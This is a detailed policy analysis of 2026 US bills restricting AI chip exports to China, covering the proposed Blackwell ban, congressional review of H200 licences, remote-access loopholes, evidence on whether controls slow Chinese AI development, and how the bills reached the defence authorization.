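The June text sets no end date for the ban on Blackwell sales, though Axios called it a two-year ban and Meeks said it would stop sales for at least two years. The two years are how long BIS must wait to change the technical limits after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". If BIS never changed the limits, the ban would continue.

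They could be changed only if a committee of officials from several departments approved the change by majority vote, Commerce consulted Congress and updated the strategy, and the change did not harm national security.

If the June text became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 April, BIS could not raise the limits before April 2029, after President Trump's term ends. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have good reason to finish it, because until 14 days after Commerce submits it, BIS would have to refuse, within one business day, every application to sell covered chips to China.

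### What Congress could do in 30 days

Before approving a sale of covered chips, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees the application, the proposed licence and its own analysis. It would have to name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that the sale would not:

- help the Chinese military, intelligence services, surveillance or cyber operations, directly or indirectly
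- reduce the supply of chips to American buyers or otherwise harm the defence industry
- weaken the American lead over China in total installed computing power
- harm US national security

BIS would have to wait at least 30 days before issuing the licence, or 60 days if the application was sent to Congress between 10 July and 7 September, when members are usually away. Congress could stop the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the President could veto.

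FDD Action (2026) described this as the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has ultimately stopped a sale. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The arms sales law gives these resolutions a fast track to a Senate vote, but the June text has no equivalent, so party leaders could let the 30 days run out without a vote.

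The certifications might be a greater obstacle than the vote. Almost any large sale adds to China's computing power, so it is hard to see how an official could honestly certify that the sale does not weaken the American lead. The military certification would be difficult too, because the Defense Department has identified Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, as a Chinese military company. But officials who favoured the sale would write the certifications, and Congress could do little about a weak one except pass a resolution. The review would make selling H200s politically harder, but it would not reliably prevent the sales.

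### An application for H200s and one for Blackwells

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to buy 10,000 H200s. Under BIS's January 2026 rule, the American exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides the case on its merits, without Congress. The exporter must explain how the buyer will keep military users from reaching the chips remotely and list the intended remote users, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also meet the volume and testing conditions. If BIS approves, the US government collects its 25% and the exporter can ship the chips, provided the Chinese government lets them in.

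If the company wants 10,000 B200s instead, BIS applies a presumption of denial, but the administration could still approve the sale or relax the policy as it did for the H200.

The table shows what would happen under the June text if it became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce submitted its strategy on 1 April.

| Date | 10,000 H200s | 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Existing licences end and BIS refuses new applications | BIS refuses |
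| 15 April 2027 | BIS may consider applications again | BIS refuses |
| 15 May 2027 | BIS, having taken 30 days, sends the case to Congress | BIS refuses |
| 14 June 2027 | BIS may issue the licence unless Congress has blocked the sale | BIS refuses |
| April 2029 | The same process applies | BIS may raise the limits and make the B200 a covered chip |

If BIS took until 15 July to send the H200 application to Congress, the summer rule would apply and the exporter could not get its licence before 13 September. Cancelling existing licences could also affect the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, if moving them to buyers on the mainland still requires one of those licences.

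Neither a good application nor a trade agreement with Beijing would get the B200s approved, and the bill gives the President no waiver. By contrast, he can bypass Congress on an arms sale by declaring an emergency. Khawam defends the difference, arguing that it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

### Easier exports for American cloud companies

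The bill would also remove some existing controls. An American company that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could send AI chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely candidates. The exemption would cover Blackwells as well as H200s, but the company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips and could not send them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

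To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. It would also need security standards, thorough customer checks, and a yearly audit or attestation. For companies that qualify, the exemption would presumably override much of BIS's November rule requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia and Singapore.

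This is a sensible trade. It would help spread American technology among allies, and a cloud company that keeps its own servers is less likely to lose them than a broker who resells them. However, a foreign company that wanted to buy the chips and run its own data centre would not benefit. The bill only calls for BIS to consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries.

### What changed in the defence bill

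Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. In July he got it into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). His April text had the same ban and 30-day wait but left out the clause on joint resolutions. Even without that clause, Congress can pass a law against a sale.

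The fullest account of the final deal is Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, published four days before the defence text of 8 December. It describes three main provisions:

- a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months
- a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips
- measures against Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres

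The shorter ban could let President Trump approve Blackwell sales before he leaves office. If the 18 months begin when the defence bill becomes law, and that happens on 1 January 2027, the ban would end on 1 July 2028, more than six months before his term does. The June text would probably have stopped him from approving those sales for the rest of his term. By mid-2028 Blackwell would be several years old, and the White House could argue for selling it on the grounds that it was no longer the best chip, as it did with the H200. If the 18 months begin only when Commerce submits a report, as in the earlier versions, the ban could end much later.

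Remote access is the main addition, because the June text controls only the movement of chips. It is unclear from Faisal's account whether the negotiators kept the cancellation of existing licences, the freeze on new ones and the exemption for American cloud companies. The cancellation and the freeze would do the most to stop H200 sales in the short term. Without them, an exporter that already held a licence could probably keep shipping, and Congress would review only new applications.

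### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that rents computing time in a Malaysian data centre can send its data over the internet and download the finished model. Export controls traditionally apply when someone ships a product or passes on software or technical knowledge, but a rented chip stays in the data centre and the customer never owns it. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said "We can't let our adversaries" get around the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

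The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA. BIS could then require a cloud company to get a licence before it let a Chinese customer use a controlled chip. The act would not itself prohibit renting chips, so its effect would depend on the rules BIS wrote. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate has apparently not voted on it, and has until 3 January 2027 to do so.

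In the meantime, BIS acted without the new power. Its November rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies controls the chips themselves, so a large Chinese developer can no longer count on renting thousands of Nvidia chips abroad. But a company could try to stay below the limit by renting fewer chips from each of several providers, and BIS could withdraw the rule as quickly as it issued it.

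Faisal reports that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the remote-access provision in the defence deal, but does not say whether the provision matches the House-passed act. If the provision gives BIS explicit authority over cloud access, the November rule would have a stronger legal basis. If it also requires BIS to use that authority, a later administration could not simply drop the restriction.

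Data centres inside the United States are a separate problem, because a Chinese customer can rent a chip in Virginia without anyone exporting it. On 8 December Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to close this gap, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*. He argued that a data centre's location should not decide whether safeguards apply. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let American cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce. Reporting would be voluntary, and a company may be slow to report a customer who pays it millions of dollars a month.

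### Should the President or Congress decide?

David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the opposition to the bill in January, argues that it is better to let Chinese AI run on American chips than to push China into making its own. On this view, strict controls gave the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Sales bring revenue to American companies and the Treasury, and a China that depends on American chips has more to lose in a dispute.

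The bill would require Commerce to determine, in the Victory Strategy, whether China would reduce its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. That is a fair test of Sacks's argument that sales would keep China dependent, although the department conducting it already supports the sales.

The White House also wants room to bargain. Sacks endorsed a complaint on X that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". A president who can offer chips, or threaten to withhold them, has something to trade for rare-earth magnets or other concessions. This argument has some merit, but it applies mainly to Blackwells, because the President could still offer H200s under the bill. If he vetoed a resolution to stop him, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto.

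The bill's sponsors object to that bargaining. Khawam describes the administration's reversals on the H20 and H200 as a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable. If the H20 was dangerous enough to ban in April 2025, a payment to the Treasury did not make it safer by August. The payment would also have been unnecessary if the administration had changed its mind about the value of keeping China dependent.

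The number of chips China could buy strengthens the sponsors' case. Khawam says that even under BIS's cap on H200 exports, China could get nearly 900,000 chips, about twice as many as Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argues that no policy can allow such sales, be enforceable and protect US security at the same time. Mast asked at the markup why Congress would not want to know what "the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries". He also presented the bill as support for Trump's existing refusal to sell the most advanced chips, and said the administration had given technical help with the January text.

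Shortly before the markup, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Several claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China. This was false, because the bill lets Congress block sales but not approve them. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the posts, but nobody has shown who did.

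Darrell Issa, who voted "present", wanted Congress to review applications at the start of the process so that the review would not delay production. In the example above, this could save the exporter a month, because Congress and BIS would work at the same time. But members would have to judge the sale before seeing BIS's analysis or the licence conditions.

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so the constitutional objection that the bill intrudes on the President's power over foreign affairs is weak. Congress has also overridden presidents on technology exports before. In 1998 it moved commercial satellites onto the stricter list of military goods because it worried about technology reaching China.

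Khawam supports congressional oversight but would prefer a review to a ban even for the strongest chips, because a statute can outlast the reasons for it. He points out that Congress has most of its influence on arms sales before the formal notice, when the State Department consults the committees in private. If a senior member objects, the department usually delays or changes the deal. A president could likewise drop a chip sale after a private objection and avoid a public defeat.

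That system depends on the administration respecting objections, and Khawam accepts that the bill's drafters probably could not assume it would. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection. If it treated chip sales the same way, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution and override a veto to stop them. The ban on Blackwells would not depend on the President respecting objections, which is a good reason to keep it in the statute even though it reduces flexibility somewhat.

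## Do chip controls slow China's AI?

Chip controls probably slow China's AI, but by less than its shortage of chips would suggest. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet in the first half of 2026 its best models were only about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers can't observe how large the gap would be without export controls, so they have to infer it from chip counts, model tests and what companies do when the rules change.

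### What would it mean for the controls to work?

The bills' sponsors talk about slowing China's AI as if it were a single goal, but it could mean any of these:

- China has fewer or slower chips.
- Chinese developers release weaker models, or release them later.
- The Chinese military gets less use out of AI.
- The United States keeps a longer lead.

A policy can achieve one of these without the others. If controls delayed Chinese models by six months and the lost sales delayed American models equally, China's models would be weaker but the American lead would not grow. ECRA's test is whether exports would contribute to another country's military potential, which is harder to measure than chips or models.

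### The case for controls and the case against

McGuire, the former National Security Council official, makes the supporters' case most fully in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written in December 2025 after President Trump announced the H200 sales. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, so the American lead rests on computing power alone. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he forecast that they would be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027.

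He also points out that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. DeepSeek had little to gain politically by admitting this, because the Chinese government wants its companies to rely on domestic chips, though a developer might also say it to excuse a weaker model.

Opponents reply that controls help Chinese chipmakers and deprive American companies of revenue that pays for research. A Brookings article quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Their best evidence is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones through four years of controls.

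Both sides may be right, but over different periods. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts.

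### How much computing power does each country have?

In *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

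Any estimate of China's computing power has to include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates these at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's computing power. The smuggled amount could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million, which would put China's share of the world total between 8% and 15%. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks.

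An earlier Epoch AI count by location gave similar results. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. All these figures exclude chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, because Epoch AI attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it.

The counts do not show how much of the gap the controls caused. McGuire says China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese buyers had taken a similar share of all the AI chips sold since, they would have about twice as many as they do. However, American technology companies have increased their spending enormously, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even with free access to chips. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributes the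 difference mainly to the controls, but part of it may be that the American companies have more money to spend.

### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even if the estimates are far off. Nvidia's output this year is larger than everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025, so China's share of the world's computing power will shrink quickly unless the country can buy, rent or smuggle a large part of what Nvidia makes.

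McGuire's forecast for 2026 has held up well so far. In his two scenarios, Huawei makes either one million or two million chips, and their combined computing power ranges from under 3% to 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the best lithography machines, so its chips hold only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as those TSMC makes for Nvidia. For now, though, the main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI expects them to run out this year.

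| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This is the best evidence that a particular control is reducing China's output, because China is short of the HBM that the United States restricted, and Huawei appears to have designed half of this year's chips to avoid needing it. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times that much HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce about 11% as much.

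Forecasts beyond 2028 are much less certain. Under optimistic assumptions about China's memory industry, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its output this year. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM only one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. Even if Futurum is right, China would still have to make the memory in large quantities.

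### Is the American chip five times better, or seventeen?

Epoch AI also expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027. Both forecasts rely on the companies' published plans, so Epoch AI's is not fully independent confirmation of McGuire's. Nvidia has reportedly delayed some of its denser systems to 2028, so the gap might widen later than expected.

The gap also depends on what one measures. Nvidia's B300 can theoretically do 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. It probably also costs about twice as much. If so, Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much processing per dollar but roughly the same memory speed. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is generating answers, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than the seventeen-times forecast suggests.

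Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them but uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. The power use is less of a problem in China, which has plenty of electricity, but such systems also need more of the chips that are in short supply.

Huawei caught up with Western chipmakers partly by using a foreign factory, and it lost ground when it had to rely more on SMIC. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which opponents can cite, found that the best Chinese chips had gone from about a tenth of the speed of their Western rivals in 2018 to about a third. But the Chinese chip in that comparison was Huawei's Ascend 910C, and many of its processors reportedly came from TSMC through the orders that evaded US controls. By Huawei's own figures, its 2026 chips are less powerful than the 910C.

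### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Its method comes from school examinations. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task so that they fit this formula as well as possible:

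chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then finds the American model closest in ability and checks when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored within three points of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, because both got nearly everything right. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers could not have trained their models on the unpublished tests.

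| Chinese model | Basis of the comparison | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, hacking skills | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

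The GLM-5.2 results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute also found that the gap in hacking skills was shrinking. Through most of 2025, the leading models with downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the closed ones, but recent Chinese models were four to seven months behind (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026).

In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that on 35 tests published by Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 did much worse in the results that British and American officials published a week after its release. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary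 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tests, and Kimi K3 in none. Those tests covered only hacking, so they don't show that Axios was wrong about other skills, but they make it look premature to say that China has erased the lead.

The newest figures are also mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days on one index but trailed the leaders by 11 to 12 points on another, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

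These results make it unlikely that controls have stopped Chinese AI or that they reliably widen the gap. Controls may still be slowing Chinese AI, since Chinese models might have caught up completely without them. The comparisons also cover only released models, so they miss any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

### Why is the lag so short?

A large difference in computing power is worth less time than one might expect, because the amount that developers use grows so quickly. McGuire says that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If the quality of a model depended only on computing power, and leading developers in each country used the same share of the national total, the lag would be:

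lag in years = log(American power ÷ Chinese power) ÷ log(4.2)

A fivefold gap would put China about 13 months behind, and a tenfold gap about 19 months. CAISI measured a lag of roughly half that or less, so Chinese developers must be making up for their shortage of chips in other ways.

Chinese developers can work around the controls by using legal chips well. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which shook confidence in the controls in early 2025, ran on H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay under the 2022 limits. Their success is stronger evidence of a gap in those first limits than of what developers can do without good chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad and copy the abilities of American models by training on their answers.

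Chinese developers can also make models that need fewer chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the October 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them cheaply. They also counted "forks", the copies of public GitHub projects that programmers make to work on. Around major US policy announcements, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project among those associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States.

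The difference is one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. It fits the argument that controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models they could run and adapt themselves. But Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim that it is causal. The Chinese government was promoting open-source software long before the controls, and the popularity of DeepSeek's models would have attracted programmers anyway. The study does not measure whether the models got better.

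### What happened when the rules tightened in November

BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is a better test, because developers have linked it to particular delays. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, planned to release GLM-5.5, a much larger model, in November but missed the date. The rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

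The report relies on unnamed people, and most of what it describes is expectation, because the rule had been in force for only a week. It also attributes Z.AI's original delay partly to American companies getting better at stopping others from copying their models. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), and says it matches models three or four times its size.

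Larger companies also reported trouble. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that even analysts in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* conceded that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, though they expected this to speed up the move to domestic chips. If Chinese releases slow in the first half of 2027, supporters will have much better evidence than they have now, but it will still be hard to separate the effect of the chip rule from the effect of the measures against copying.

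### How much longer could controls make the American lead?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The looser one would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, the United States would enforce its rules on renting and smuggling, and withdraw the H200 licences.

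| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking does badly | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group says tighter controls would double the 2027 gap, from sixfold to twelvefold. By the formula above, doubling the gap adds about six months to China's lag. In 2030, the difference in lag between the two policies would be about ten months if Chinese chipmaking did badly and about four if it did well. These are probably overestimates, because the same formula predicts a much longer lag today than CAISI found.

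Rhodium Group describes the dispute over whether a few extra months matter as one about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, think the first country to automate this work fully could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States can slow down for safety only if China does too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, treats it as another step in the normal development of AI. If he is right, a lead of a few months is a modest commercial advantage and probably not worth a serious dispute with the Netherlands and Japan.

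### Do controls limit military use?

None of these estimates shows how much computing power the Chinese military has. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category. US officials have linked Tencent and one of Shuwei Shao's companies to the military, but those links do not show how anyone used the chips.

An army also needs far fewer chips to use a model than a company needs to train one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. The larger version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 could hold the whole model, with a few more for working memory. Huawei will make more than a million chips this year, and the government can give the military first claim on them. No realistic control could stop a determined state from getting a few hundred chips.

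Controls could still delay the best models available to China's military and make them expensive to run on a very large scale, for example to analyse surveillance video from a whole country. In the tests closest to a military task, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated, undefended company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 is clearly behind, but it would already be useful to a military hacking unit, and anyone can download it.

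### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

David Sacks's dependence argument holds only if Chinese companies want American chips and the Chinese government lets companies import them. The offers of the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026 tested both conditions.

Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips. Peddie reports in *Chinese AI GPU needs and ambitions* that demand for them stayed strong even while the Chinese government warned against using the H20. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the training, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers now use more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

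China's government has been much less willing. It discouraged purchases of the H20, then held up imports of the stronger H200 for months. Beijing's city government wants all its AI chips to be Chinese by 2027, and other large cities are aiming for 70%. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero earlier in 2026.

After China refused the H20, the United States offered something better, and China held that up too. McGuire's view that the refusal was a tactic to get a better offer was reasonable in December 2025, but it looks less likely now. China may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. The simpler explanation is that its government meant what it said about self-reliance and was willing to accept slower progress in AI to achieve it.

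China's policy on letting in Nvidia's chips has not been completely consistent, and companies buy them quickly when the government allows it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Nvidia's sales that quarter were therefore about four fifths of Huawei's expected quarterly average.

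Those purchases probably did little to hold Huawei back. A shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, so it can sell nearly all of them whether or not Nvidia is in the market. For the same reason, banning Nvidia's sales would not do much to increase Huawei's output in the next year or two. In the short term, H200 sales would mostly add to China's computing power, as supporters of controls say.

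The opponents' argument is stronger over a longer period. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Nvidia's software improved partly because demanding customers used it heavily for difficult work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way, but that the process has barely begun. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that controls encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Selling H200s might slow this down, but only if the Chinese government let in enough of them for developers to stop using Huawei's chips, and it has shown no sign of wanting that.

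### What have the controls cost American companies?

Individual rules have been expensive for Nvidia. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that the 2025 restrictions would cut the company's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. If a fifth of Nvidia's revenue still came from China, it would have sold about $28 billion there in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, instead of $2.4 billion.

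But Nvidia has not lost anything like that amount, because it sells almost everything it can make, and chips it can't sell to China generally go to other customers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, 103% more than a year earlier. It expects $130 billion in the next quarter, without assuming any sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

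Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders during the quarter. It evidently has more money than it wants to spend on research, so the claim that lost Chinese sales are depriving its research of funding is not convincing at present. That claim would become more convincing if demand elsewhere fell and Nvidia had chips left over.

Companies that depend more on China, such as makers of chipmaking machines, have a better case. Still, a 2024 CSIS study of thirty companies, also cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found no harm to their innovation. That is some reassurance, but the study came out only about two years after the October 2022 controls, and a company that cuts its research budget may not fall behind its competitors for several years.

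## How did three of the bills reach the annual defence bill?

The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are all in the final text of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which Congress is close to passing. Negotiators can remove provisions that were in earlier drafts. In 2025 they took out a chip provision that the Senate had passed in its defence bill.

### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

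That provision was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which Senator Jim Banks championed. It would have made chipmakers give American companies priority before exporting chips to China or another "country of concern", according to The Hill (2025). If an American cloud company and a Chinese one had each wanted 10,000 of the same chip, and Nvidia had only 10,000 to sell, it would have had to sell them to the American company. While demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, the act could have worked much like an export ban.

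The Senate passed its defence bill, including the act, in early October 2025. Nvidia led lobbying against the act with White House backing, The Business Times reports, and negotiators dropped it from the final text in December. BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

### June to October 2026

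The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the defence bill. In June the House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Other committees handle export controls, so the sponsors of the chip bills had to get their bills attached to the defence bill.

House members filed several of the bills as amendments to the defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists one from Brian Mast, apparently the AI Overwatch Act, that would require licences for "certain integrated circuits". This amendment had 37 sponsors, including four Democrats. One of the four, Gregory Meeks, had wanted a stricter bill in January. Members also filed the Chip Security Act and at least four of the smaller April bills.

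On 30 June the House rejected, by 224 votes to 198, the rule that would have opened debate on the defence bill and allowed votes on 312 amendments. The rule would also have attached the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification requirements for voters. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats overwhelmingly opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. Sponsors attach bills to the defence bill because it always passes, but in July its passage looked less certain than usual.

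The chip bills made more progress in the Senate. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) cites reports on 14 July that all three would go into the Senate's version of the defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "inserting negative content about China" and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. He threatened no specific retaliation in the remarks Chow quotes.

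By late September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, including the AI Overwatch Act, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The same method had worked in 2025. Elizabeth Warren, who cosponsors the act in the Senate, warned publicly that corporate profits could override national security.

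By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate had not. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) therefore compared the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. The three bills were formally in a weaker position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier, when the full Senate had already voted for it.

### The Huang affair and the licence records

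By early November the press had reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He has since admitted the relationship but denied sharing sensitive information, and Beijing denies that she is a spy.

Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after the reports. The board later rehired him, and an investor has sued the board over that decision.

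The affair mattered to the bills because Huang had long been the best-known advocate of looser controls. On 12 November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to The Korea Times. By then, members of both parties were pressing for the three bills and the Remote Access Security Act. Republicans were still talking about getting restrictions into the defence bill, which suggests the July plan had not settled the matter.

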